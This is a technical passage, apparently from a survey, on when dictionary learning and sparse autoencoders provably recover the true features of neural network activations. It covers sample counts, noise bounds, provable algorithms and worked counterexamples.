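Four samples from each true triple of atoms are enough. Any three samples lie in some three-dimensional space, and a fourth random sample has probability zero of falling into that space unless all four came from the same triple. A rival triple can only account for samples within a three-dimensional space, so if it accounts for more than three, they all came from one true triple, which produced only four. Each of the 560 rival triples therefore accounts for at most four samples. To cover all 2,240 samples, each must account for exactly four, all from one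 true triple. The spans of the rival and true triples then match, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

The larger count gives a stronger guarantee, because one fixed list of 940,800 codes works for every dictionary that meets the spark condition. With the smaller count, the dictionary is fixed first, and randomly drawn codes then determine it with probability 1. Hillar and Sommer compare this to picking a random number between 0 and 1, which differs from any given number with probability 1, although no number in that range differs from all of them. Someone studying one trained network has one fixed dictionary, so the smaller count is the relevant one.

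For m atoms with k active in each sample, the count (k + 1)·C(m, k) assumes exactly k + 1 samples on every set of k atoms. With 16 atoms and three active, that means four samples on every triple, or 2,240 in total. If each sample activates a triple at random, it takes about 7,200 samples to have an even chance of covering every triple at least four times, and about 10,000 for a 99% chance. The count also grows quickly with k, reaching 56,056 when six of the 16 atoms are active.

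Requiring continuous weights excludes features that are either on or off. Such features produce only one distinct activation per support, however many samples there are. If three on/off features always appear in pairs, the data consist of a₁ + a₂, a₁ + a₃ and a₂ + a₃. A dictionary with those three sums as its atoms reproduces each sample with one nonzero weight instead of two, so it is sparser than the true dictionary.

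Varied weights aren't quite enough either, if they happen to line up. Cohen and Gillis show that k + 1 samples per support can fail to determine even a three-atom dictionary. Here is a case with k = 2, where the true atoms are the coordinate vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃:

| True atoms in use | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₂, e₃ | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 3, −1) |
| e₁, e₃ | (1, 0, −1) | (4, 0, −1) | (9, 0, −1) |
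| e₁, e₂ | (1, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | (3, −1, 0) |

The samples in each row lie in the plane of two true atoms. The samples in each column also lie in a plane, but it is spanned by two atoms of a different dictionary, whose atoms are (2, −3, 1), (3, −4, 1) and (6, −5, 1). For example, (0, 1, −1) is −3 times the first of these plus 2 times the second. Both dictionaries therefore code each of the nine samples with two atoms. Such cases refute a theorem that Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki published in 2005, though random weights would produce such a case with probability zero.

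Cohen and Gillis also rule out such coincidences without a probabilistic argument. A rival plane that differs from a true plane meets it in a line, which contains at most one sample because no two samples are parallel. Three such planes can cover at most three samples in the true plane, so a fourth sample forces one rival plane to coincide with the true plane. Two rival planes remain, so three samples are enough for the next true plane, and two for the last. Nine samples split as four, three and two therefore always determine the dictionary, provided the later samples lie off the planes already matched, while nine split evenly may not.

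For dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, they extend this argument to a bound of order m³/(m − k)² samples, which grows only polynomially. This approach suits fairly dense codes. For m = 16 and k = 3, their simpler theorem requires 18 samples in the span of every 15 atoms, with any 15 of the 18 linearly independent. At most 14 of these samples can then omit any given atom, so each of the 15 atoms must be active in at least four samples. That takes 60 nonzero weights, but 18 samples with three each have only 54, so no data with codes this sparse can satisfy the condition. Later work on such dictionaries, which *BLISS* (2026) summarises, instead requires every minimiser of a suitable sparsity-promoting objective to be the true dictionary, up to order and scale.

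### Fewer supports

Both of Hillar and Sommer's counts require every combination of k atoms to occur in the data. This is implausible for text, where many combinations of features never occur. In *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) replaced this requirement with a much weaker one, the singleton intersection property, which holds when, for every atom, the supports that contain it have only that atom in common.

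The simplest example arranges the 16 atoms in a circle and uses only the runs of three neighbours, from {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} round to {16, 1, 2}. Atom 3, for instance, is the only atom in all three of {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. So these 16 supports can replace the full set of 560 three-atom supports. When m = k², one can also arrange the atoms in a square grid and use the rows and columns as supports, since each atom is the only one in both its row and its column.

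Something like this property is unavoidable. Suppose feature 1 never occurs without feature 2, as "cat" might never occur without "animal". Then

x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ = x₁(a₁ − a₂) + (x₁ + x₂)a₂,

so a dictionary with a₁ − a₂ in place of a₁ reproduces every sample with the same supports. Nonnegative weights stay nonnegative, so an SAE's ReLU would not exclude this rival. No amount of further data of the same kind would exclude it either. The data would have to include cats without animals, which is impossible if one feature implies the other.

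Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also requires every atom to belong to the same number of supports, r. The theorem can be applied to a selection of the supports in the data, so the others don't have to meet this condition. For the 16 runs of three, r is 3. Each selected support needs more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) samples in general position, here at least 1,121, because the proof still uses the pigeonhole argument.

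| For m = 16 and k = 3 | Supports that must occur | Samples on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed list of codes, for every dictionary with the spark condition | 560 | 1,680 | 940,800 |
| Random weights, for one given dictionary | 560 | 4 | 2,240 |
| Runs of three neighbours, with noise allowed | 16 | 1,121 | 17,936 |

Garfinkle and Hillar's result requires far fewer supports than the random-weight result, but far more samples of each. The number of samples per support still grows with C(m, k), so it becomes enormous unless k is small.

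With fewer supports, the dictionary doesn't even have to meet the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions: the coordinate vectors e₁ to e₅, and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The spark condition fails for k = 2 because v − e₁ = e₃ + e₅, which gives one vector two different 2-sparse codes. But suppose the atoms are arranged in a circle in the order given, and each sample uses only two neighbouring atoms. The theorem requires linear independence only for the atoms in two supports taken together. The only linearly dependent set of four atoms is e₁, e₃, e₅ and v, and no two neighbouring pairs make up that set, because e₃'s only neighbours are e₂ and e₄. The theorem therefore applies, and 16 samples on each of the six pairs determine the dictionary.

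Garfinkle and Hillar's example shows that a dictionary can be unique even when its codes are not. A researcher who knows the dictionary still could not tell whether the activation v − e₁ came from v and e₁ or from e₃ and e₅. They therefore guarantee unique codes only if the recovered atoms meet the spark condition.

### Noise

Real activations never fit y = Ax exactly, so a theorem that assumes an exact fit would have little bearing on them. Garfinkle and Hillar therefore allow the rival dictionary B to reconstruct each noiseless sample Ax with an error of up to ε. They show that every atom of A then lies within C₁ε of some rescaled atom of B, so the error bound is proportional to the noise. The constant C₁ depends on A, the supports and the weights.

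When k = 1, if cᵢaᵢ and tᵢb differ by at most ε, dividing by cᵢ shows that aᵢ and (tᵢ/cᵢ)b differ by at most ε/|cᵢ|. So the error bound for an atom that occurs with weight 5 is one fifth of the bound for an atom that occurs with weight 1.

The guarantee holds only up to a certain noise level, beyond which atoms can merge. If two perpendicular unit atoms each occur alone with weight 1, the point halfway between their tips is 1/√2, or about 0.71, from each. When errors that large are acceptable, another dictionary can use a single atom at that midpoint for both samples. In this case Garfinkle and Hillar's condition requires ε to be below 1/√2, which is exactly the level at which the merger becomes possible.

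For larger k, the true and rival spans nearly coincide instead of matching exactly, and the proof has to follow the error as it intersects one span with another. If two planes meet at a small angle, a slight tilt of either can swing their common line a long way. Garfinkle (2020), in *A Tale of Two Dictionary Learning Problems*, describes controlling this as the main challenge of the proof. He and Hillar solved it with a known result about projecting a point onto several spaces in turn. The constant that comes out is

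C₁ = (r + 1)·(length of the longest atom) / ((1 − ξ)·L).

Here ξ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 if the spans of some supports meet at small angles. L measures how far the samples on a support are from being linearly dependent. It is the shortest length that a combination of k samples on one support can have when its weight vector has unit length, divided by √k.

L depends on the worst k samples. With 1,121 samples on a triple of atoms, there are about 234 million ways to choose three samples, and some choice will be extremely close to dependent. For Gaussian weights and nearly perpendicular atoms of length 1, L is around 10⁻⁹. The theorem then guarantees recovery only if the noise is smaller than about a billionth of an atom's length. Garfinkle reports that a reviewer was concerned about the size of C₁. He replies that quantities like L are known to be reasonable for many random distributions,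 and that simulations with small random dictionaries suggest that the part of C₁ involving ξ is reasonable too. His simulations used the grid arrangement and did not cover the case where many samples share one small span.

This is probably a weakness of the proof more than of dictionary learning. The proof uses only k samples from each support and has to allow for the worst k, while a rival dictionary has to fit all 1,121. Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which dictionary learning recovered the original atoms from noisy data. The theorem itself shows that stability is possible in principle, but it gives no usable noise level even for this small example.

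### A dictionary that is too large

So far B has had the right number of atoms, but in practice a researcher picks some width m′ without knowing m. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if m′ is smaller than m, no dictionary of that width can reproduce the data to within ε, for ε small enough. If m′ is somewhat too large, the theorem still guarantees that

m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

of the true atoms appear in B, up to noise.

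The formula comes from counting how many rival supports each rival atom belongs to. In the example with 16 atoms and 16 runs of three, each true support matches a rival support of three atoms, so the rival supports contain 48 atoms, counting repeats. No rival atom can belong to more than r = 3 rival supports, because the spans of any four true supports have only zero in common. If a rival atom belongs to three, the three matching true supports must share an atom, and the rival atom is close to a multiple of it. With 16 rival atoms, each must belong to exactly three rival supports to reach 48, so the whole dictionary is recovered.

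Suppose the researcher picks m′ = 18. If only 11 rival atoms filled three places each, the other seven could fill at most two each, for a total of at most 47. So at least 12 rival atoms fill three places, and at least 12 of the 16 true atoms appear in B. The formula gives the same number, 16 − 2 × 2. The other six rival atoms can be anything, and the theorem doesn't show which atoms in B are the true ones. The larger dictionary also has more possible supports, 816 instead of 560, so each true support now needs at least 1,633 samples.

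The guarantee weakens quickly as m′ grows. At m′ = 24, one and a half times the true size, it covers no atoms. When each atom belongs to only two supports, as in the grid arrangement, it stops covering any atoms at twice the true size.

### From uniqueness to a search

All the sample counts above are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar call the number of samples needed "a basic open problem". Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeded in computer experiments with less data than their theorems require. Garfinkle calculated how the chance of success grows with the number of samples, and found that a small fraction of his count should nearly always be enough. That calculation deserves less weight than the experiments because it treats every way of dividing the samples among the rival's supports as equally likely, while a uniqueness claim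 has to exclude every rival, including one that divides them in an unlikely way.

Cohen and Gillis observe that, for k = m − 1, the dictionary is never unique if every support has fewer than k + 1 samples.

The sample counts also depend on how the search limits nonzero weights. Most of these results limit every code to k nonzero weights, but a researcher may instead minimise the total number of nonzero weights over the whole dataset, which allows some samples to use more than k. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the solutions to this problem are unique in the same sense, given enough data. For the 16 runs of three, their theorem requires 12,641 samples per support, or 202,256 in all. It does not cover the L1 penalty that usually replaces this total.

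These theorems also don't supply a practical algorithm. They guarantee that a method that reproduces the data from sufficiently sparse codes has found the true dictionary, but they don't show how to find such codes. The proofs do suggest an exhaustive search. With random weights and no noise, four samples that lie in a common three-dimensional space must share a support, so one could test every set of four, collect the three-dimensional spans and intersect them to get the atoms. For 2,240 samples, there are about 10¹² sets of four to test, and the number grows roughly as the (k + 1)th power of the number of samples. Cohen and Gillis describe a similar search for their own setting, liken it to one proposed by Aharon and colleagues, and call it computationally impractical.

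## Algorithms that provably recover the dictionary

The sample counts in the last section are large because the proofs recover the span of each set of k atoms separately. If the supports are random, a proof can instead use each atom's behaviour across the whole dataset, which reduces the number of samples needed from combinatorial to polynomial. Random codes also make efficient algorithms possible, because simple statistics such as correlations show which samples share an atom.

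### Features as the sparsest rows

Spielman and colleagues proved that the dictionary can be recovered when it is square, meaning it has as many atoms as dimensions, and its atoms are linearly independent. If the columns of Y are the N activations and the columns of X are their codes, then Y = AX, where A is the dictionary. Row i of X contains the value of feature i in every sample. Because A is invertible, the rows of Y span the same space as the rows of X. That space also contains every linear mixture of the features, so the problem is to tell the features from the mixtures.

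Suppose each feature is active in a random 10% of samples. At least one of any two features is then active in about 19% of samples, and a mixture of the two can cancel only in the 1% where both are active. The mixture is therefore nonzero in at least 18% of samples, compared with 10% for a single feature. Mixtures of more features are usually even denser, so the sparsest rows are the individual features.

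When the supports are independent and the weights are independent and symmetric, on the order of m log m samples determine the dictionary with high probability. This order is optimal when each sample has about one active feature, because it takes about m log m samples for every atom to appear at least once.

Searching for the sparsest row directly is hard, so Spielman and colleagues again replace the number of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values. Their algorithm, ER-SpUD, picks a sample y and solves a linear program that minimises ‖wᵀY‖₁ over all vectors w with wᵀy = 1. The row wᵀY is a mixture of features, and the constraint makes its entry for the chosen sample equal 1.

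Suppose that sample has weight 2 on one feature and 1 on another. The first feature's row multiplied by 1/2 satisfies the constraint, as does the second feature's row unscaled. If the two features are about equally active over the dataset, the first option gives an objective value half as large, so the program tends to return the row of the sample's strongest feature. When all weights are ±1, no feature is strongest, so a second version of the algorithm uses the sum of two samples, in which a feature they share can have weight 2. After running the program on many samples, a greedy step keeps the sparsest linearly independent rows and solves for A.

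Spielman and colleagues prove that this works for k up to order √d, given order d² log² d samples. They conjectured that order d log d samples would be enough, and *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) proves this for a modified version of the algorithm. The proofs use randomness only to establish a few properties of the codes. *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) lists these properties. One is that every mixture of two or more features is nonzero in at least 11/9 times as many samples as the average feature.

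The √d limit is inherent to this method. When active features have weights of ±1, the program can also satisfy the constraint by mixing the sample's k active features, with coefficients of size 1/k and matching signs. In a typical other sample, about k²/d of those features are active and their random signs partly cancel, so the mixture has an absolute value of about 1/√d. A single feature's row has an average absolute value of k/d. Once k is well above √d, the mixture's average is smaller, so the program returns the mixture instead of a single feature. Spielman and colleagues prove that the method almost certainly fails when k is above order √(d log d).

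Their simulations on random data needed far fewer samples than the combinatorial counts. With up to m = 60 atoms and up to k = 10 active, a variant of ER-SpUD solved almost every case from 5m log m samples. In the largest case, that is about 1,230 samples, compared with a combinatorial count, (k + 1)·C(m, k), of 8.3 × 10¹¹. K-SVD, a popular method that alternates between updating codes and atoms, sometimes got stuck in a wrong solution even with quite sparse codes and five random starts.

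### Samples that share an atom

The row method fails for overcomplete dictionaries. To isolate feature i, w would have to be perpendicular to every atom except aᵢ, which is impossible for at least some features when m is greater than d. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, start from pairs of samples instead. If the atoms overlap little, two samples with a large inner product probably share an atom.

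In a small example, the dictionary has 16 unit-length atoms in 15 dimensions. The atoms point to the corners of a regular simplex, so any two have inner product −1/15. Each of 1,200 samples is the sum of two randomly chosen atoms with random weights of ±1.

1. Connect two samples if their inner product is above ½ in absolute value. Samples with no common atom reach at most 4/15, or about 0.27, while samples with exactly one common atom reach at least 0.8. Every connection therefore indicates a shared atom. A few connections are missing, because a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ are perpendicular although they use the same atoms.
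2. Test whether three connected samples share a single atom. Samples on {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} do, while samples on {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are also all connected but have no atom common to all three. To distinguish these cases, count the samples that are connected to all three. For the first trio, nearly every sample that uses atom 1 qualifies, about 135 in total. For the second, a sample has to use two of the atoms 1, 2 and 3, and only about 15 qualify.
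3. Start from one connected pair, such as {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and collect every sample that passes this test with them. Samples that use atom 1 have expected counts of at least 135, and the others at most 25. A threshold of 75 therefore picks out the 150 or so samples that use atom 1. If the starting pair shares two atoms, the result merges two clusters, and the algorithm discards it in favour of the smaller ones.
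4. Recover the atom from its cluster. Two samples that share only atom 1 have a positive inner product if their weights on it have the same sign, which makes it possible to split the cluster by sign. Averaging one half, about 75 samples, keeps a₁ and mostly cancels the other atoms, because their signs are random. The result is typically about 0.12 from a₁ or −a₁.

(The paper's formula for the threshold, Nk/(10m), gives 15 here, which is too low for such a small dictionary.)

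In general, the method works for k up to the order of the smaller of m^(2/5) and 1/(μ log d), where μ is the mutual coherence. Testing groups larger than triples raises the m^(2/5) limit towards √m. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs about m²/k² + mk² samples. The m²/k² term is roughly the number of samples needed for every pair of atoms to occur together, whereas the uniqueness results in the last section required every set of k atoms to occur together.

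A polynomial running time can still be impractical. For a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least 1/64, so 1/(μ log d) is at most about 8. With 8 active features, m²/k² is over 10¹⁰ samples, which make about 10²⁰ pairs to compare. Arora, Ge and Moitra say that the running time may be too long for large problems and suggest using faster versions of the clustering to find a good starting point for K-SVD.

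Without random signs, the small overlaps between atoms could all add up, and the connection step would be safe only for k²μ below ½. The averaging step would also fail in general, because nonnegative weights do not cancel. An alternative to averaging is to take the direction of greatest variance in each cluster, which tolerates weights with a nonzero mean but leaves an error that more data can't remove.

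*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) describes another remedy, subtracting one sample from another. The weights in the difference y − y′ = A(x − x′) are symmetric around zero, though up to twice as many features are active. Subtraction also doesn't remove correlations between features. The average of (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) is twice the covariance of features i and j, and the proofs require this average to be zero or very small.

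### Improving a rough dictionary

Most practical methods alternate between estimating the codes from the current dictionary and estimating the dictionary from the current codes. Each step depends on the other being roughly right, so theorists study how close the first guess has to be for the method to recover the dictionary.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, analyse a standard version of alternating minimization. Each round finds the codes by basis pursuit with a small permitted error, sets their small entries to zero, fits the dictionary to all samples by least squares and rescales the atoms to unit length. If every starting atom is within 1/(2592k²) of the true atom, the bound on the error at least halves in each round. The method needs on the order of m² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and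 can reuse them in every round. The dictionary need only satisfy the RIP with δ₂ₖ below 0.1, a weaker condition than low coherence.

The theorem explains why alternation can converge, but its conditions are too strict to cover any real network. It allows k, the number of active features, only up to order d^(1/6), which is 4 for d = 4,096 before constants. The constants make the limit far stricter. Each round multiplies the error bound by 25,050μ₁k³/√d, where μ₁ is at least 1, and this factor must be below ½ for the proof to work. Even with one active feature, that takes more than 2.5 billion dimensions.

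Later analysis relaxed the requirements considerably. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) observed that simple alternating methods were faster and more accurate than the provable algorithms and needed fewer samples. If the true codes were known, the squared reconstruction error would be a convex function of the dictionary, with its minimum at the true dictionary. The algorithm doesn't have those codes, but codes computed from a roughly correct dictionary are accurate enough to update the dictionary in roughly the right direction.

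To make this precise, let z be the current estimate of an atom a, and let the next estimate be z − ηg, where g is the update direction and η the step size. Suppose that

⟨g, z − a⟩ ≥ α‖z − a‖² + β‖g‖² − ε

for positive constants α and β and a small bias ε. If η is at most 2β, expanding the square shows that the new squared error is at most (1 − 2αη)‖z − a‖² + 2ηε. The error therefore shrinks geometrically until the squared error is about ε/α. The update doesn't have to be the gradient of anything the algorithm can compute.

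Arora and colleagues' simplest update rule, which a network of simple neurons could carry out, leaves an error of order √(k/d) per atom. A more careful update makes this error negligible. The simple rule needs on the order of mk samples per round, up to logarithmic factors, and allows k up to order 1/(μ log d). They add that alternating minimisation doesn't seem to work for k much larger than this, even in experiments.

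The starting dictionary still has to be close to the true one. For k = 10, Agarwal and colleagues require every starting atom to be within 0.000004 of the true atom. A refinement step in the paper by Arora, Ge and Moitra requires a distance of at most 0.001. The 2015 theorem allows a distance of a small constant divided by log d, where 1/log d is about 0.12 at d = 4,096. A random unit vector in that space is typically about 1.4 from any given atom, so none of the three theorems covers a random start. Arora and colleagues instead compute the starting dictionary from the data by reweighting samples using pairs of other samples. This works even if m is unknown.

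### More than √d active features

All the methods for overcomplete dictionaries so far handle at most roughly √d active features. Barak and colleagues exceed this limit by averaging a high even power of ⟨y, u⟩ over the samples y, where u is a unit vector. With perpendicular atoms and very sparse, symmetric codes, the average fourth power is roughly proportional to the sum of ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴ over the atoms aᵢ. This sum is 1 if u is an atom and ½ if u is halfway between two atoms. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so covariances alone can't identify the atoms.

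Finding where such a polynomial is largest is hard, and dense codes can create many false peaks. The sum-of-squares method replaces this search with a convex problem. It looks for a list of averages that could plausibly come from a probability distribution over the best vectors, rather than for a single best u. "Plausibly" means that the average the list gives for the square of any low-degree polynomial is never negative. Because the list describes all the atoms at once, the algorithm reweights it with a product of random linear functions, which occasionally favours one atom strongly enough for an eigenvector calculation to extract it. Repeating this recovers the other atoms.

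The method runs in polynomial time for k up to order d^(1−δ), for any fixed δ above zero, and does not need low coherence. If a small constant fraction of the features is active, the running time rises to roughly d^(log d), which is about 10³⁰ for d = 4,096. Barak and colleagues say that the method is efficient only in theory. It also recovers the atoms only approximately, and Arora and colleagues calculate that reducing the error to 1/k, as most applications would need, makes the running time exponential.

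Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) give a better method for recovering square dictionaries when the codes are dense. They still search for a sparse row, but require w to lie on a sphere instead of the plane wᵀy = 1. This makes the problem nonconvex, but they show that with enough random data it has no false minima, so a suitable descent method succeeds from any starting point. The number of active features can be a constant fraction of d.

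*On Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries from Incomplete Samples* (Nguyen, Soni and Hegde, 2018) compares several of these methods and is the source for the running time of the linear programs below. It also adapts the 2015 updates to samples with missing entries. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Dictionary | Active features k | Samples N | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
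| Linear programs (Spielman and colleagues) | Square | √d | d², or d when modified | At least d⁴ |
| Search on the sphere (Sun, Qu and Wright) | Square, well conditioned | Constant fraction of d | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Correlations (Arora, Ge and Moitra) | Low coherence | Smaller of m^(2/5) and 1/μ | m²/k² + mk² | dN² |
| Alternation from a good start (Agarwal and colleagues) | RIP | d^(1/6) | m² | N basis pursuits and one least-squares fit per round |
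| Neural updates (Arora and colleagues) | Low coherence, m of order d | 1/μ | mk per round | mdN per round, plus md²N for the start |
| Sum of squares (Barak and colleagues) | m of order d, atoms well spread | d^(1−δ) | Polynomial | Polynomial |

### Whether the L1 objective has the right minimum

Other researchers have studied whether the true dictionary minimises a natural objective, regardless of the algorithm used. If it doesn't, better optimisation of that objective won't help recover it. Gribonval and Schnass studied the most obvious objective, the sum of the absolute values of the code coefficients, minimised over all dictionaries with unit-length atoms and codes that together reproduce the data exactly.

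The case of two perpendicular atoms shows why this can work. If both atoms are rotated by a small angle φ, a sample that used one atom with weight 1 now needs weights of cos φ and sin φ, so the sum of its absolute weights rises to about 1 + φ. For a sample that used both atoms, the sum changes by about φ times the difference between its two absolute weights, and with random signs these changes average out to zero. As long as some samples use one atom alone, every small rotation raises the total over all samples, so the true dictionary is a local minimum.

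If the atoms overlap, some changes to the dictionary lower the l1 objective for samples with many active features. In *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, Wu and Yu (2015) found a nearly exact condition for the true dictionary to be a local minimum when the dictionary is square and the weights are Gaussian. It is a local minimum when the average number of active features is up to order 1/μ², and generally is not when that average is larger. Gribonval and Schnass had needed the total number of atoms to be of order 1/μ², which is much stricter. Both results need N of order m log m.

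To test the condition, Wu and Yu generated 2,000 samples at a time from dictionaries of ten atoms and started an alternating algorithm at the true dictionary. When each feature was active independently, the algorithm began to move away from the true dictionary close to the predicted boundary. Beyond that boundary, any algorithm that successfully minimises the L1 objective will return the wrong dictionary.

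Below the boundary, the theorem's guarantee is only local, so other minima may exist, and the theorem doesn't show how to reach the right one. Known results are also weaker for overcomplete dictionaries. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Geng and colleagues proved that the true dictionary is a local minimum for low coherence and k up to order √d, but their proof required on the order of m⁵k/d² samples.

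Global results exist for dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions. The bound of Cohen and Gillis from the last section, of order m³/(m − k)² samples, holds however the codes arise, as long as the samples are well spread over the spans of m − 1 atoms. The bound is proportional to m if a fixed share of the code entries is zero, even 10%. In the densest case, k = m − 1, it grows as m³, and this growth is unavoidable. With four atoms and three active, Cohen and Gillis construct 32 samples, eight in the span of every three atoms, that fit two different dictionaries. One more sample on any of those spans is enough to rule out the second dictionary. As with the nine-sample example in the last section, random codes would produce such samples with probability zero.

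Hu and Huang (2023) replaced the limit on k with a condition on the whole dataset, which *BLISS* restates. Every feature is first scaled so that its total activity, the sum of its absolute values over the samples, is 1. The condition is that any mixture of features with weights v has a total activity of at least the length of v, with equality only for single features. Under this condition, the dictionary of smallest volume that reproduces the data, with each feature's total activity limited to 1, is the true one up to order and scale.

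For two features with weights of ±1 and random signs, let s be the share of each feature's activity that occurs without the other. The sum of the two features then has total activity 1 + s. The condition requires this to exceed √2, so each feature must occur alone more than 41% of the times it is active, which still allows the two to occur together more than half of those times.

*BLISS* extends the result to dynamical systems driven by unknown sparse inputs. In its experiments, recovery went from failure to perfect success as the inputs became sparser and the record longer. The theorem is about the best solution to a nonconvex problem, but the paper doesn't prove that its algorithm finds that solution. The theorem also can't apply directly under superposition, because the volume it uses, the square root of det(AᵀA), is zero for every overcomplete dictionary.

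### Assumptions behind the guarantees

The algorithms make different assumptions, but the guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries all require features to be nearly independent and active about equally often, with a probability of order k/m in the simplest versions. Some limit on dependence is unavoidable, because the data can't determine the atom of a feature that never occurs without another, as with "cat" and "animal" in the last section. Barak and colleagues add that if two features are always active together, with independent Gaussian values, any rotation of their atoms within the plane they span fits the data equally well.

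Partial dependence is less serious, but the theorems allow only a limited amount. Arora, Ge and Moitra have a version in which two features can occur together up to d^ε times as often as chance would predict. This version limits k to order d^(1/4−ε/2), so ε has to stay below ½, and at d = 4,096 the factor has to be less than 64. If two features each occur in one text in 10,000, and half of the texts with one also have the other, they occur together 5,000 times as often as chance would predict.

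Several of the proofs also assume that active weights are well away from zero, so that a threshold can separate active features from interference. Features that are often only weakly active violate this assumption. Most of the methods assume m or k is known.

Noise affects some of these theorems less than the uniqueness results of the last section. ER-SpUD requires an exact fit, but the correlation method works with independent Gaussian noise, because such noise changes the inner products between samples only slightly. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to σ²/ε², where σ is the noise level and ε is the permitted error in each atom. The guarantee does not cover noise aligned with the atoms, such as a systematic error in the model y = Ax.

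## What minimising the loss of a sparse autoencoder recovers

A sparse autoencoder can have zero reconstruction error with the wrong dictionary, so the dictionary that minimises its loss depends on whether the loss also includes an L1 penalty.

### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong atoms

Suppose a network represents four features in two dimensions: "warm" along (1, 0), "cold" along (−1, 0), "loud" along (0, 1) and "quiet" along (0, −1). Suppose also that an SAE has four latents and no offsets, and that each latent encodes and decodes with the same vector. If those vectors are the true atoms, the latents equal the positive and negative parts of y along each axis, and the reconstruction is exact.

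The same is true if all four atoms are rotated by 45°, because any vector is the sum of its positive and negative parts along any two perpendicular axes.

| Text | Activation y | True code | Sum of weights | Code with rotated atoms | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 |
| warm and loud | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| very warm, slightly loud | (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 3 | 2.12, 0.71 | 2.83 |

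Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error on every possible activation, so more data can't distinguish them. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, which only cover alternative dictionaries whose codes are as sparse as the true ones. The rotated atoms fall outside the theorems because they need two latents to represent "warm".

A sparsity rule can distinguish the two dictionaries if the data are suitable. When only one feature is ever active, a TopK SAE with k = 1 has zero error with the true atoms, but with the rotated atoms it reconstructs (1, 0) as (½, ½). Adding a small L1 penalty also makes the loss lower for the true atoms on such data. If some texts have two active features, and every active feature has strength 1, the true atoms have the lower total L1 penalty only when more than 2 − √2, or about 59%, of texts have a single active feature. Below that share, the rotated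 atoms have the lower penalty.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the general condition for features that appear one at a time. The reconstruction loss is zero if and only if

aᵢ = Âσ(Eaᵢ) for every feature i,

where E is the encoder, Â the decoder and σ the activation function. This only requires each atom to survive a round trip through the SAE. They show a trained example with four features in which the loss is close to zero and none of the learned directions match the true ones.

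### When one feature is active at a time

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when an SAE trained only to reconstruct its input returns the true code exactly, up to order and unused latents. In their model the features are independent, nonnegative and identically distributed, and each is zero with probability S. The SAE has no offsets and ties its decoder to its encoder.

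Their positive result covers the limit as the sparsity S approaches 1, where almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature. If no two atoms have a positive inner product, an encoder made of the true atoms gives a positive value only to the active feature's latent, and the ReLU sets the others to zero. The code is exact and the loss is zero, so the true dictionary is a minimiser.

Both conditions are strict. For single features to dominate, the average number of active features has to be well below one. At an average of 0.1, about 95% of the nonzero activations have exactly one active feature. The condition on inner products also limits superposition. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that at most 2d directions can satisfy it, which is 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions.

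Cui and colleagues also state that the minimiser is unique up to order when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. The warm and loud example is a counterexample, because it meets their conditions and the rotated atoms also have zero loss. In their proof, they reduce the claim to the equation A = Wᵀσ(WA), where W is the encoder, but solve it only for two perpendicular features in two dimensions, where the solution is unique.

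They argue that SAEs generally fail when features are less sparse. For atoms arranged as opposite pairs or regular polygons, they state that the true atoms still minimise the loss but the SAE returns the wrong codes. In one example, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), which gives the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reduces the second and strongest feature to a fifth of its true value and misses the third.

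The codes (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2, 0) give the same activation, so no encoder could determine from it which code was the true one. The atoms are correct even though the code is not unique.

The claim about the minimiser holds for opposite pairs, because the reconstruction is exact, but it isn't right as stated for polygons. The proof shows only that the reconstruction error averages to zero, which isn't enough to make a solution optimal. Suppose there are three atoms at 120° and the features are independently 0 or 1, each with probability ½. When two features are on, the SAE reconstructs only half of the activation. Making its weights about 10% larger lowers the mean squared error from 0.094 to 0.075.

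In the synthetic test, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the average number of features that activate each latent fell as the features became sparser. The theory predicts a change in this direction, though 200 nonzero atoms in 20 dimensions can't all have nonpositive pairwise inner products.

### What the reweighted loss changes

Cui and colleagues propose to improve recovery by weighting the coordinates of the activation differently. If the SAE has the true atoms and r = x − x̂ is the error in its code, the reconstruction error is Ar. The ordinary loss is therefore rᵀAᵀAr, averaged over samples, whereas the loss one would like to minimise is rᵀr. With a diagonal matrix Γ of weights, the loss becomes

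rᵀAᵀΓ²Ar,

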